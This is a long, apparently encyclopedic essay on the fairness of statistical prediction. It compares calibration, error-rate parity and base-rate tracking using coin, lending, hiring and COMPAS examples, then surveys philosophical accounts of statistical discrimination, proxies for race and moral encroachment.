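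To prove it, Smola and Smola treat the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each test checks one direction, and the groups pass if the arrow doesn't extend in that direction. A finite list of tests leaves other directions unchecked. Since the arrow has some length, a test in its own direction will detect the difference. For example, two groups of loan applicants could have the same average income and the same share of high earners, while one has more people with almost no income. A lender that compared only those two figures would miss this.

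The theorem sets a very demanding standard because any difference between the groups' data counts as a failed test, even if it doesn't involve the model's decisions or anything people would consider unfair. If a regulator cares only about weighted sums of 20 particular measurements, 20 tests are enough. Smola and Smola also leave out causal ideas of fairness and those that compare individuals.

A longer list of tests still helps. Smola and Smola prove that a calibrated score has to come closer to perfect prediction as it passes more well-chosen tests of whether people with the same outcome receive the same scores. After *m* such tests, the average distance between score and outcome in each group is at most

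1 / (√(m + 1) × gap in base rates)

This limit is weak when base rates are close. The average distance for a calibrated score can never exceed 0.5, and with a gap of 10 points the formula does not tighten this bound until the score has passed about 400 tests. Real data can be much easier to check than the worst case. When Smola and Smola chose the most informative comparisons of Black and white defendants in the COMPAS records, the difference remaining after two comparisons was too small to measure.

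## Which statistical measure, if any, shows that a prediction is fair?

A calibrated score usually can't also have equal error rates across groups, but the proofs of this don't establish which of the two fairness requires. One way to find out is to take a prediction that is clearly fair and see which measures it fails. Fairness doesn't require satisfying any measure that a perfectly fair prediction can fail.

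### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) applies this method to an imaginary game. The organisers give each player a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then send each player at random to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the player's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm would predict better.

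In room A, 12 players have coins with a 75% chance of landing heads, and 9 of those coins land heads. The other 8 players have coins with a 12.5% chance, and 1 lands heads. In room B, 10 players have 60% coins, of which 6 land heads, and 10 have 40% coins, of which 4 land heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of players who get heads | 69% | 52% |
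| Average score of players who get tails | 31% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

Hedden checks eleven measures that scholars have proposed as requirements of fairness. The algorithm fails all of them except calibration within groups. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results can't explain these failures. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50%, but it treats players with identical coins the same way.

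The argument works for people as well as coins. Hedden imagines randomly assigning real people to the two rooms, where each person has a calibrated score for default or reoffending. The same gaps can appear, and nobody would say the scores were unfair to people because of their room.

His argument for calibration is brief. If scores were miscalibrated, the same score would be evidence of a different risk in each group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness. The earlier lender that ignored income had calibrated scores for both groups, but it refused many good borrowers in Riverside.

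Calibration can also require using group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% coin and everyone in room B has a 30% coin. The only calibrated scores are 10% for A and 30% for B, so the algorithm has to use the room. Hedden says that if fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to groups, he would drop the requirement of blindness. An insurer that knew only its drivers' sex would then have to use that information to keep its scores calibrated.

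### One threshold, different error rates

The coin game illustrates a point that Corbett-Davies and Goel brought into the debate about algorithms. According to Hedden, they think fairness requires equal treatment of marginal cases. For example, the safest applicant a bank refuses from group A should be as risky as the safest it refuses from group B. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, so they can differ even when the bank holds everyone to the same standard.

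In the lending example, the bank's false positive rate was 22.9% for A and 10% for B. Suppose 700 more members of A apply, all certain to repay, and the bank lends to them all. Its false positive rate for A falls to 11.4%, although it treats every original applicant as before. The bank could therefore nearly close the gap by advertising to rich members of A.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. If the scores are calibrated and the threshold is appropriate, Long says, people who are wrongly flagged can complain that the prediction was mistaken. But a higher false positive rate in their group doesn't show that belonging to it put them at greater risk of such a mistake. Miscalibration, by contrast, has the same effect as inappropriate thresholds. If a score of 25% meant a real risk of 30% in one group and 20%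 in another, a bank that used a threshold of 25% for both would be stricter with the second group.

### Should average scores follow base rates?

The philosopher Benjamin Eva thinks fairness doesn't require calibration. In his counterexample, an algorithm scores drivers from four equal-sized groups using only their credit history.

| | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
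| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

These scores are miscalibrated by age. Among drivers who score 5%, the old are safer than the young, and among those who score 10%, the young are safer. But these differences cancel out, so young and old drivers have the same average risk (3.75%). They also have the same average score (7.5%), so Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both.

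Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, doubts that many people would agree. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver, and it is little comfort to that old driver that the algorithm favours other old drivers. The algorithm also gives half the young drivers twice the score of the other half because of their credit, which is unrelated to their risk.

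Eva proposes **base-rate tracking**, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. He argues that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups must correspond to a difference in their behaviour or other relevant properties.

Base-rate tracking is weaker than calibration but still incompatible with equal error rates except in trivial cases, as Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. The earlier proof for calibrated scores helps explain why, since it used only the fact that each group's average score equals its base rate. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) weaken calibration in another way, to a condition they call Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates in some non-trivial cases. This compatibility doesn't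 show that a score meeting both conditions is fair.

### What unequal errors suggest

A court that uses risk scores has to decide how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one. Deborah Hellman argues that fairness requires the court to weigh these errors in the same way for Black and white defendants. The ratio of false positives to false negatives is one clue to whether it does. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged about 151 Black defendants for every 100 Black reoffenders it missed. For white defendants, the figure was 76.

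We might see such figures if a court cared less about wrongly jailing Black defendants, but they could also result from different base rates. The bank in the lending example uses the same threshold and weighs errors the same way for both groups, yet it wrongly refuses 160 members of A and misses 60 defaulters, while for B it makes 80 errors of each kind. Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a sign of unfairness but not proof. Babic and Johnson King, who think fairness means caring equally about each group, also treat it as evidence, which further facts could outweigh.

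According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Patty and Penn's hiring example shows why someone might want this standard in addition to calibration. The employer hired no women because its test measured their skill less well than men's, and calibrated scores would not have changed that. A second test for women would have let it hire some of them without affecting the men. On Lazar and Stone's view, an employer who could easily add that test but didn't would be treating women unfairly if women were already disadvantaged.

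### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Defenders of calibration often say it makes a score mean the same thing for different groups. Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose an algorithm gives a score of 8 out of 10 to equal numbers of people in eight groups. The table shows the share of each group who later have the outcome.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
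| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people with a score of 8, 80% of each racial group and 80% of each age group have the outcome, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It isn't calibrated by sex, because 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women with that score have the outcome. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we consider only her race or only her age, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we consider all three.

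Philosophers call the choice between these figures the **reference class problem**, and they have argued about it since the nineteenth century. Calibration doesn't solve it. Hu adds that someone who had solved it could look up each person's correct risk and wouldn't need calibration as a reassurance. The problem is easy to miss in the coin game because each label gives the player's true chance, but courts have no such label for a defendant.

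When a score is calibrated by race, a judge who knows only a defendant's score and race has no reason to adjust the score for race. But the judge may have a reason after learning more. In Hu's example, 70% of Black women and 65% of white women have the outcome, so race becomes informative again once the judge knows a defendant's sex.

Hu thinks the same problem affects any attempt, including Eva's, to use a group statistic to show that an individual was treated fairly. Eva is more optimistic about group measures. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* argues that they are at least as powerful as individual measures for diagnosing bias. This can be true even if Hu is right, because an auditor can find that an algorithm is biased without knowing anyone's true risk. Hu accepts that calibration may help diagnose bias.

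### Groups with a history

Rooms A and B also differ from races in that nobody has been oppressed for being in room B. Hedden concedes this, and that race affects the features used to predict people's behaviour, while rooms don't affect the coins. He replies that a single fair case that violates a measure is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it.

This counts against the claim that fairness between any two groups requires, say, equal accuracy, but not against a claim limited to groups that have suffered injustice. Lazar and Stone make such a claim because they think the reasons to care about unequal accuracy depend on the facts of a particular society. Equal accuracy might therefore matter between races but not between rooms.

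Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann question whether researchers can separate race or sex from other features. Suppose an algorithm without data on sex learns that maths graduates make successful programmers. If society steers men towards maths and women away from it, being likely to study maths may be part of what it means socially to be a man. On this view, sex affects the recommendation even though it isn't in the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong version of the view, on which we can learn nothing meaningful about fairness between men and women from equal figures for the two groups. On a weaker version, anyone who relies on such figures should explain and defend their account of what sex or race is.

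Other critics object to statistical measures more generally. Green and Hu directed their warning against confusing a formal definition of fairness with fairness itself at the impossibility results, but it could apply equally to a developer who declares a tool fair because it passes a calibration test. Zhang (2022) argues in *Affirmative Algorithms* that most of the prominent measures, including equal false positive rates, equalise some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy doesn't ensure equal justice.

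### The same test in ordinary hiring

*Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2024) tests the case for calibration with a hiring example, because people have thought about discrimination in hiring for much longer than they have thought about algorithms. 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past sexism kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. Among both men and women, the hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones.

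The committee approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84%) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom only 18 (27%) are qualified. Yet its error rates are equal for men and women, and researchers who sent it identical applications under male and female names would find no discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that many people would agree that the committee is fair.

To make its approval equally reliable for both sexes, the committee would have to demand stronger evidence from women than from men. This is direct discrimination, and Phelps's unprejudiced employer did the same.

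Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if unequal reliability is fair in hiring, and sentencing is no different in this respect, it can't be unfair in sentencing. He is confident that our views on hiring and sentencing should match, but less sure which view should change. He leans towards thinking that fairness in sentencing doesn't require calibration, but he doesn't claim that it requires equal error rates instead.

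Hedden could answer that the committee gives verdicts rather than probabilities, and he already denies that verdicts have to be equally reliable. If the committee estimated each applicant's chance of being qualified, he could still say that those estimates should be calibrated. But to calibrate them, the committee would have to give a woman a lower estimate than a man with the same application, which many people would find unfair even before it hired anyone.

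### The case for a single formal test

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) thinks the one formal test of a procedure's fairness is whether its predictions are equally reliable in every group. In the lending example, the bank passes this test because, in each group, 60% of the people it refuses would have defaulted and 90% of those it accepts will repay. Hinsch previously supported a measure based on error rates, but now says that was a mistake.

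Hinsch's main argument concerns what a decision-maker knows. When a bank refuses an applicant, it knows her score but not whether she would have repaid. The false positive rate describes only people who would repay, so the bank can't use it alone to judge how likely its refusal is to be a mistake. It can judge this directly from the PPV. Hinsch also points out that unequal error rates may result from different base rates, and that we have to check how reliable the predictions are to find out whether they do.

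Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he isn't carrying a bomb. For this passenger, the false positive rate is his risk of being wrongly flagged. Hinsch replies that airport staff can't share his certainty, and that nobody has a general duty to act on what other people know about themselves. This answers a passenger who demands that staff believe him, but not one who objects to how often the system stops innocent people from his group. An airport can estimate that rate for each group without knowing which passengers are innocent, and it could take this into account when choosing a system.

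Hinsch also worries that if regulators accept either kind of measure, companies can choose the one that suits their commercial interests, which he calls "fairness shopping". A single test would prevent this, but his own test has problems. Hedden's coin game fails it because predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. Hinsch also wants equal reliability across all demographic groups, which by Hu's reasoning only a perfect predictor could achieve. Hinsch allows some tolerance, but someone still has to decide which groups to check, and he argues that lists of protected traits have no fundamental moral significance.

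He thinks unequal error rates matter as a question of distributive justice, which concerns who ends up with the benefits and burdens. A fair procedure can still produce an unjust result if, for example, it leaves few women in senior jobs, or if a low credit rating harms a poor person far more than a well-paid professional.

### Is it the prediction or the decision that is fair?

Much of this dispute depends on whether fairness is a property of a prediction or of what someone does with it. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) links equal predictive accuracy to what we should believe about a person. The balance between false positives and false negatives matters because acting on a mistaken belief can harm people, and the amount of harm depends on the action.

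Hedden is mainly concerned with predictions, and accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. He compares this to a congestion charge that reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. A city could cut taxes for people on low incomes instead of abandoning the charge. Similarly, a court could keep accurate scores and use different thresholds for different groups. Long also supports different thresholds when errors harm one group more, for instance if unnecessarily high bail is a heavier burden on a disadvantaged group.

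In the lending example, the bank's average scores are 30% for A and 20% for B, which match the base rates. But the bank refuses 40% of A and 20% of B, so its threshold turns a 10-point gap in risk into a 20-point gap in refusals. The scores meet Eva's demand for a corresponding difference between the groups, but the refusals don't.

People who disagree about which predictions are fair could therefore still agree on a policy of calibrated scores and separate thresholds. But the developer of a risk score often can't control how a court or bank will use it, and Hedden accepts that there may then be good reason to change or abandon a fair algorithm. Separate thresholds also mean treating people with the same risk differently. A bank that accepted a higher risk of default from A than from B would lend to some members of A while refusing members of B who were equally likely to repay. This would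 be unfair to B by Corbett-Davies and Goel's standard of equal treatment at the margin, even if it made the bank's error rates more equal.

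## What makes it wrong to act on an accurate generalisation?

Statistical measures of fairness compare groups, but a person refused a loan usually wants to know whether the bank wronged him. The bank in the earlier example knows only its applicants' groups and refuses everyone in A because 30% of them default. It refuses Daniel, who would have repaid, as would most of A's applicants. The bank's figures are right and nobody there dislikes A. Some philosophers think the bank wrongs Daniel just by believing he is a risk, but on most accounts of discrimination any wrong lies in the refusal. Other philosophers defend the refusal.

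### The case for generalising

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends acting on generalisations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that every rule generalises. A fixed retirement age for airline pilots grounds some who could still fly safely, and a speed limit slows down drivers who could safely go faster. Judging each pilot separately would still involve generalising, because a doctor who tests a pilot's reflexes relies on what usually happens to pilots with slow reflexes.

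For Schauer, a generalisation about a group is sound if its members have the trait more often than other people do, even if most of them don't have it. The bank's belief about A is sound in this sense even though 70% of A's applicants repay. Schauer thinks that acting on sound generalisations is usually permissible, but he makes exceptions. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) quotes a passage in which he explains the ban on sex discrimination as a deliberate "underuse" of generalisations about sex, because people tend to exaggerate them and rely on them too much. This reason depends on human error, so it would not apply to a bank whose model gave sex exactly the weight that the data supported.

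In 2004 the philosopher Mathias Risse and the economist Richard Zeckhauser defended some racial profiling by the police, though not abuse or harassment. They assumed that members of certain racial groups commit certain crimes at a higher rate, and that stopping or searching them more often helps to reduce those crimes. If 2% of people in one group and 1% in another carry an illegal weapon, police who stop 1,000 people from each group would find 20 weapons in the first and 10 in the second. They would also stop 980 people from the first group who had no illegal weapon.

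Risse and Zeckhauser's defence depends on how much harm profiling itself adds for those 980 people. They think a stop hurts mainly because of the racism that surrounds it, so ending profiling would remove little of the harm while the racism remained. But profiling may make the racism worse. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, cite Annabelle Lever's suggestion that profiling encourages people to think some races are naturally prone to certain crimes. If she is right, profiling causes part of the harm that Risse and Zeckhauser attribute to the surrounding racism. The premise about crime rates is also hard to check with police records, because where the police look affects how much crime they record.

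### Treating people as individuals

Daniel's most obvious complaint is that the bank judged him by his group. According to Starr's *Statistical Discrimination* (2023), the US Supreme Court has "emphatically and repeatedly" rejected group statistics as a justification for otherwise illegal discrimination.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that evidence about an individual is statistical too. If the bank checked whether Daniel had paid his rent on time, it would learn only that people with records like his usually repay, so it would still be judging him by a group, in this case punctual tenants. Without any such generalisations, the bank could not predict whether anyone would repay.

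Lippert-Rasmussen proposes instead that treating people as individuals means using the right kind and amount of evidence about them. On this view, the bank wrongs Daniel if it could easily have checked his rent record but did not. If no record was available, he seems to have no complaint. The complaint also weakens as data improve. Davies and Douglas think it has less force against machine-learning tools than against the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, an older tool that predicts reoffending from only 12 variables. A bank that knew thousands of facts about Daniel could include his race among them and still have plenty of evidence about him as an individual.

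In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) agrees that the requirement does not rule out generalising. He bases it on respect for autonomy, people's capacity to shape their lives through their own choices. A bank that refuses Daniel a loan without considering how he has handled money ignores how his choices have shaped his life. This explains why a rent record differs from race even if both predict default equally well, since Daniel chose to pay his rent but did not choose his race. But the bank could give his record its full weight and then raise his estimated risk slightly because of his race. Many people would still object, though it isn't clear that the bank would be failing to respect his autonomy.

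### Disrespect

In a later book, Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it shows disrespect for a person. Acting on an accurate statistic can still show such disrespect. Suppose the bank's managers would have looked for a better way to assess applicants if the statistics had supported refusing everyone in B. By accepting the same result for A without looking further, they give A's interests less weight than B's. But if they would have treated B the same way, they seem to show Daniel no disrespect.

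Deborah Hellman thinks that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Whether an act demeans people depends on what it means in a particular society rather than on what the decision-maker thinks. Davies and Douglas compare such meanings to buying chocolate. A customer who hands over money and leaves with the chocolate has bought it, whatever she believes she has done. A bank that refused left-handed people because of an equally accurate statistic would harm them as much as it harms Daniel, but probably wouldn't demean them. Refusing Black applicants in the United States has a different meaning because of practices such as redlining. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) describes how civic organisations engaged in redlining drew neighbourhood boundaries with racist intentions to influence who got a mortgage.

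Secret discrimination is a problem for this account. If nobody outside the bank knows that it uses race, its refusals may express nothing to anyone. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, adapts Eidelson's theory to algorithms and accepts that secret discrimination may be morally neutral in limited cases. Defenders of the account can reply that an act keeps its meaning even if its victim never suspects anything. But Daniel loses the loan whether or not the bank's method becomes public, and he may care more about that than about what the refusal means.

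### Compounding an earlier injustice

Suppose more members of A default because employers kept them out of well-paid jobs. Hellman argues that the bank then has a strong reason not to hold the results against them. In her view, someone compounds an injustice if they add to the harm it did to a victim and do so because of the injustice or its effects. For example, if a life insurer found that women who have suffered domestic abuse die younger and charged them more for that reason, it would compound the abuse.

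Hellman thinks an action compounds an injustice only if it adds to the harm and is done because of the injustice or its effects. A shop that opens near a recently robbed competitor may add to the harm of the robbery, but on her view it compounds the injustice only if it opens because of the robbery or the difficulties the robbery caused.

In the example, Hellman's objection depends on the statistic reflecting a real difference, because the bank could not hold the effects of an injustice against people if the injustice had no effects. But Daniel's own complaint is uncertain, since the injustice may never have affected him. Eidelson gives the example of a wealthy recent African immigrant to the United States who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. The decision doesn't add to any earlier racial injustice against her, but he finds it just as troubling. Hellman's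 account seems to give the clearest complaint to applicants whom injustice has made poor, including some who would default.

Eidelson's main objection concerns criteria that would be useful even in a just society. He imagines a state that denies a prisoner early release because a personality test shows he is prone to violence. The prisoner would have passed if he had not been abused as a child. Eidelson thinks the state does not wrong him by using the test, because it cares only about his propensity to violence, not its cause. A bank that refuses people with low incomes could defend itself in the same way. Hellman replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions here.

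Eidelson suggests that Hellman's examples trouble us for other reasons. The insurer makes life worse for women who are already badly off, and it may seem to accept the abuse by profiting from it. The second concern applies to a bank that uses race as a sign of poverty caused by racism, but not to one that simply asks about income.

### Inequality that follows group lines

In his 2021 article, Eidelson puts more weight on **patterned inequality**, meaning inequality that follows race, sex or another socially important trait. He argues that it does more damage than the same amount of inequality without the pattern. People learn to treat the visible trait as a sign of hidden ones, and those judged this way adapt. In Coate and Loury's model, for example, workers acquire fewer skills because employers expect less of them. If the disadvantaged group also lives and socialises apart, one member's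 bad luck reduces the opportunities of others. Stigma also makes the rest of society less sympathetic to the group, which Eidelson illustrates by contrasting the response to crack cocaine in Black American communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

Accurate predictions can keep this pattern going. In the lending example, a bank that knew exactly who would default would still refuse 30% of A and 20% of B. Eidelson thinks imperfect predictions usually make the difference larger, because people from a disadvantaged group who would succeed tend to look less like other successful people. In the same example, the bank with imperfect scores refused 40% of A and 20% of B.

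Similarly, Kassam and Marino would judge racial discrimination by algorithms on whether it worsens or reduces existing racial inequality. They contrast this with actuarial fairness, the insurance industry's principle that premiums should match expected losses. If racism made Black people sicker and their treatment more expensive, that principle would require insurers to charge them more for health insurance.

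The argument from patterned inequality doesn't identify a wrong to Daniel in particular. He has a claim because lending to people like him would help change the pattern, while someone in B who is equally poor and reliable has no such claim. Eidelson accepts this, and also accepts that the argument fails if changing the decision would make the pattern worse, for instance because new borrowers default and lose their homes. On the earlier credit-score figures, patterned inequality might be a reason to lend to an applicant with a 30% risk of default but not to one with a 60% risk, whose score the loan would probably lower.

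If discrimination is wrong because it harms individuals, Daniel has a complaint of his own. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen argues that indirect discrimination by algorithms is bad when it causes harm, and that unequal statistics are not bad in themselves. He imagines a hospital whose software diagnoses tumours correctly for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients. If the hospital can't improve the software's accuracy for minority patients, making it worse for majority patients would produce equality without helping anyone.

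Thomsen argues that missing out on a university place harms some people more than others, often because they are already disadvantaged. Unequal treatment can also stigmatise other members of their group. He therefore rejects the objection that, if a university has 100 places, changing how it predicts applicants' performance makes no difference to the total harm because the same number still miss out. In Daniel's case, the harm would depend partly on whether he could borrow elsewhere.

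### Reliable people who cannot prove it

Daniel might also complain that he has a harder time proving he is reliable than someone in B does, a problem Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. Poverty and discrimination can leave reliable people with records that make them look unreliable, such as short credit histories or gaps in employment. When the bank uses scores, it refuses twice as many reliable applicants from A as from B.

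This objection accepts that people with such records default more often. It also explains why Daniel has a complaint and someone who would default does not. But the bank can't tell the two apart if they have the same score. Grant thinks a procedure's fairness can depend on facts the decision-maker doesn't know. If so, a bank that has done everything it can may still be using an unfair procedure, though it would be harsh to blame the bank. Daniel has a much stronger complaint if the bank could have accepted other evidence, such as his rent record, and chose not to.

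### Testing the accounts on age, sex and race

Many people accept higher car insurance premiums for young drivers, while lower pensions for women are more controversial. Suppose men live an average of 20 years after retirement and women 23. Ignoring interest, savings of £100,000 would buy a man a pension of £5,000 a year and a woman about £4,350. The average man and woman would receive the same total, but a woman who dies early would get less than a man who dies at the same age.

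None of these objections requires the group statistic to be false, but they apply differently to the two cases and to police stops based on race.

| Objection | Could the statistic be true? | Young drivers pay more | Women get lower pensions | Police stop one race more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the individual | Yes, but it may be too crude | Applies if the insurer ignores driving records | Applies if the scheme ignores available health information | Applies if the police ignore behaviour |
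| Shows disrespect | Yes | Weak | Disputed | Strong |
| Compounds injustice | Yes, if injustice helped cause the difference | Weak | Weak if the cause is biological | Applies if injustice raised crime |
| Entrenches group inequality | Yes | Weak | Strong if women already have less | Strong |
| Hides reliable people | Yes | Strong until drivers have a record | Doesn't clearly apply | Strong for innocent people |

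Patterned inequality best explains why people tolerate pricing by age. A driver who pays more at 20 can expect to pay less at 50, so the practice doesn't leave the same people permanently behind. The demand to treat people as individuals explains the difference much less well, because a careful 18-year-old with no driving record is in much the same position as Daniel. Accounts based on compounding injustice and disrespect also explain why people tolerate pricing by age, but they give less guidance on pensions. If biology alone explains why women live longer, paying them a lower pension doesn't compound an injustice, though it may still widen a gap in retirement income that began with lower pay.

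Eidelson's account gives a reason to oppose racial profiling that doesn't depend on how politely the police behave. Risse and Zeckhauser could reply that if profiling reduces crime, it also helps disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Eidelson would have to take that benefit seriously, because his argument depends on profiling's overall effect on inequality.

However, patterned inequality doesn't explain every rule against using a trait. British insurers can't charge young men more than young women, although men are not generally the disadvantaged sex. A young man with a clean record who was charged more might object that the insurer ignored how he drives, even if his premium did nothing to entrench inequality between the sexes. Eidelson doesn't claim that every protected trait needs the same justification.

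### Is using a proxy any better?

The bank might stop using race and rely on postcodes and occupations instead. In the earlier example, those two variables almost reproduced the difference in risk between A and B. Davies and Douglas consider a stronger case in criminal sentencing, where a machine-learning tool finds a **perfect proxy** for race, a combination of other variables that captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending. Adding race to the tool would then not change anyone's risk category. They ask whether using this proxy would be as wrong as using race directly.

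Suppose one sentencing tool uses race and another uses a perfect proxy for race. Both would sort people identically, so they would be equally bad if the wrong lay in who receives harsher sentences. Their effects could still differ if people found the explicit use of race more humiliating. The proxy would not clearly be fairer as a procedure either. Someone who objects to using race because people can't control it should also object to using a parent's criminal record, as some sentencing tools do.

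A perfect proxy sometimes leads to more equal sentences than an imperfect one. Suppose economic deprivation raises a group's reoffending rate by 10 percentage points, but strong family ties lower it by 6. The group's rate is then 4 points higher than it would be without either influence. An older tool that measures only deprivation would put the difference at 10 points, while a perfect proxy would put it at 4. If the older tool instead missed some of the deprivation, switching to a perfect proxy could make sentences less equal.

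Davies and Douglas think the social meaning of a proxy depends on how closely it follows race and whether people know this. They imagine two towns, one entirely white and one entirely Black, where residents of the white town hate everyone in the other without knowing its racial make-up. If they keep avoiding the other town after learning its make-up and the racism that caused it, their avoidance comes to express racial disrespect. This would be much less clear if one town were only 55% white and the other only 55% Black. By the same reasoning, a court that knowingly uses a perfect proxy for an oppressed race, and does nothing about its effects, may show as much disrespect as one that uses race itself.

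Using a proxy for a trait can affect results more than using the trait itself. Thomsen compares two models in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*. The first adds 2 points to a woman's score, while another feature can add up to 100. The second leaves out sex but gives up to 5,000 points for a feature that tends to be higher among women. Only the first model discriminates directly, but sex may hardly affect its results, while the proxy may almost determine the second model's results. Thomsen therefore rejects the idea that direct discrimination is always worse than indirect discrimination.

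These arguments also apply to correcting a tool by setting different risk thresholds for different races. Davies and Douglas accept that such a correction might count as direct discrimination. But if the uncorrected tool already contains a near-perfect proxy for race and has similar effects, leaving race out may be no better morally.

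## Do fairness norms ask people to disbelieve accurate statistics?

Most objections to refusing Daniel a loan concerned what the bank did, but some philosophers think a belief can also be unfair. Their usual example comes from a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin gave in 1995 at the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington, the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman saw him walking through the club, handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin told her that perhaps a uniformed attendant could help. All the club's attendants were in uniform.

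Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all the attendants were Black. The woman's guess that he was an attendant therefore fitted the base rates, as Gendler notes in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011). If there were 30 Black attendants and two Black members in the building, 94% of the Black men there were attendants. She clearly made some kind of mistake. If her mistake was believing what the statistics supported, fairness would seem to require people to ignore accurate statistics.

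### Gendler's dilemma

Ignoring base rates usually leads to errors. Gendler borrows an example from a CIA manual, in which a pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked him. The pilot identifies planes correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. Out of 100 planes, he would identify 29 as Cambodian, but only 12 of those would be, so the chance that his attacker was Cambodian is 41%.

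Gendler argues that people who reject racism but live in a society structured by race face one of two problems. Either they fail to take in accurate information about racial groups and reason worse as a result, or they take it in and have to use mental effort to control the associations it creates. She concludes that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable".

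Part of Gendler's evidence for the second cost comes from experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Richeson. White students talked politely with a Black or a white experimenter, then named the ink colours of words that spelled other colours. Those who had talked with a Black experimenter did worse on average, especially if an implicit association test had shown that they readily linked Black people with negative words. Gendler thinks controlling these associations had tired them. But the association test used general words such as "harmful", so the experiments don't show that knowing an accurate statistic has this effect.

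One reply is that people don't always use everything they know. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) argues that people can arrange their surroundings so that biased associations don't come to mind. For instance, an employer who reads applications without names still knows the statistics but has fewer chances to apply them. Trying to stay ignorant would be a poor alternative because, as *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* points out, someone who didn't know a stereotype couldn't recognise when others were wronging somebody by applying it.

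Knowing a base rate also doesn't commit anyone to a particular conclusion about an individual. Franklin was wearing a suit, not an attendant's uniform. If one attendant in a hundred was out of uniform, the club would have had two Black members and, on average, 0.3 Black attendants in ordinary clothes. The chance that a Black man in a suit was an attendant would be about 13%, so the woman could have accepted every figure about the club and still concluded that Franklin was probably a member.

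### How moral stakes could raise the standard of evidence

Sometimes there is no such clue. In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, the philosopher Rima Basu imagines leaving a restaurant where 90% of the valets are Black, in a hurry to get her car. Barack Obama has said that every Black professional man his age has been handed someone's car keys outside a restaurant. The statistic may be the best evidence available, but many people would still object to relying on it.

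**Moral encroachment** is the view that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs to be justified. The argument begins with ordinary beliefs. A woman driving to a supermarket can assume it is open without being certain. If she urgently needs something there, she should check, even though her evidence is the same. How much evidence she needs therefore seems to depend on how bad it would be to be mistaken. Supporters add that harm to other people counts too, so a belief that might wrong someone needs more evidence than a harmless one.

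In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger distinguishes accepting a claim from thinking it probable. Accepting that Franklin is an attendant means treating the matter as settled and ignoring the chance that he isn't. Bolinger argues that the woman may do this only if that chance makes no difference to what she should do, or if her evidence is of a kind that rules it out.

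Suppose she is 94% sure that Franklin is an attendant, and that getting her coat quickly is worth 1 point while treating a member as a servant loses 30. Asking him for her coat is then worth 0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 30 = −0.86 points on average, so she should wait for someone in uniform. If she were certain he was an attendant, she should ask him. She therefore has to consider the 6% chance that he is a member when she decides what to do, but she can still believe there is a 94% chance that he is an attendant.

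Bolinger argues that many people make the same assumption about Black Americans, and that together these mistakes deprive them of chances to show their status and limit their opportunities. Someone who knows this has a stronger reason not to add another such mistake, even if a single one may seem too trivial to justify losing 30 points.

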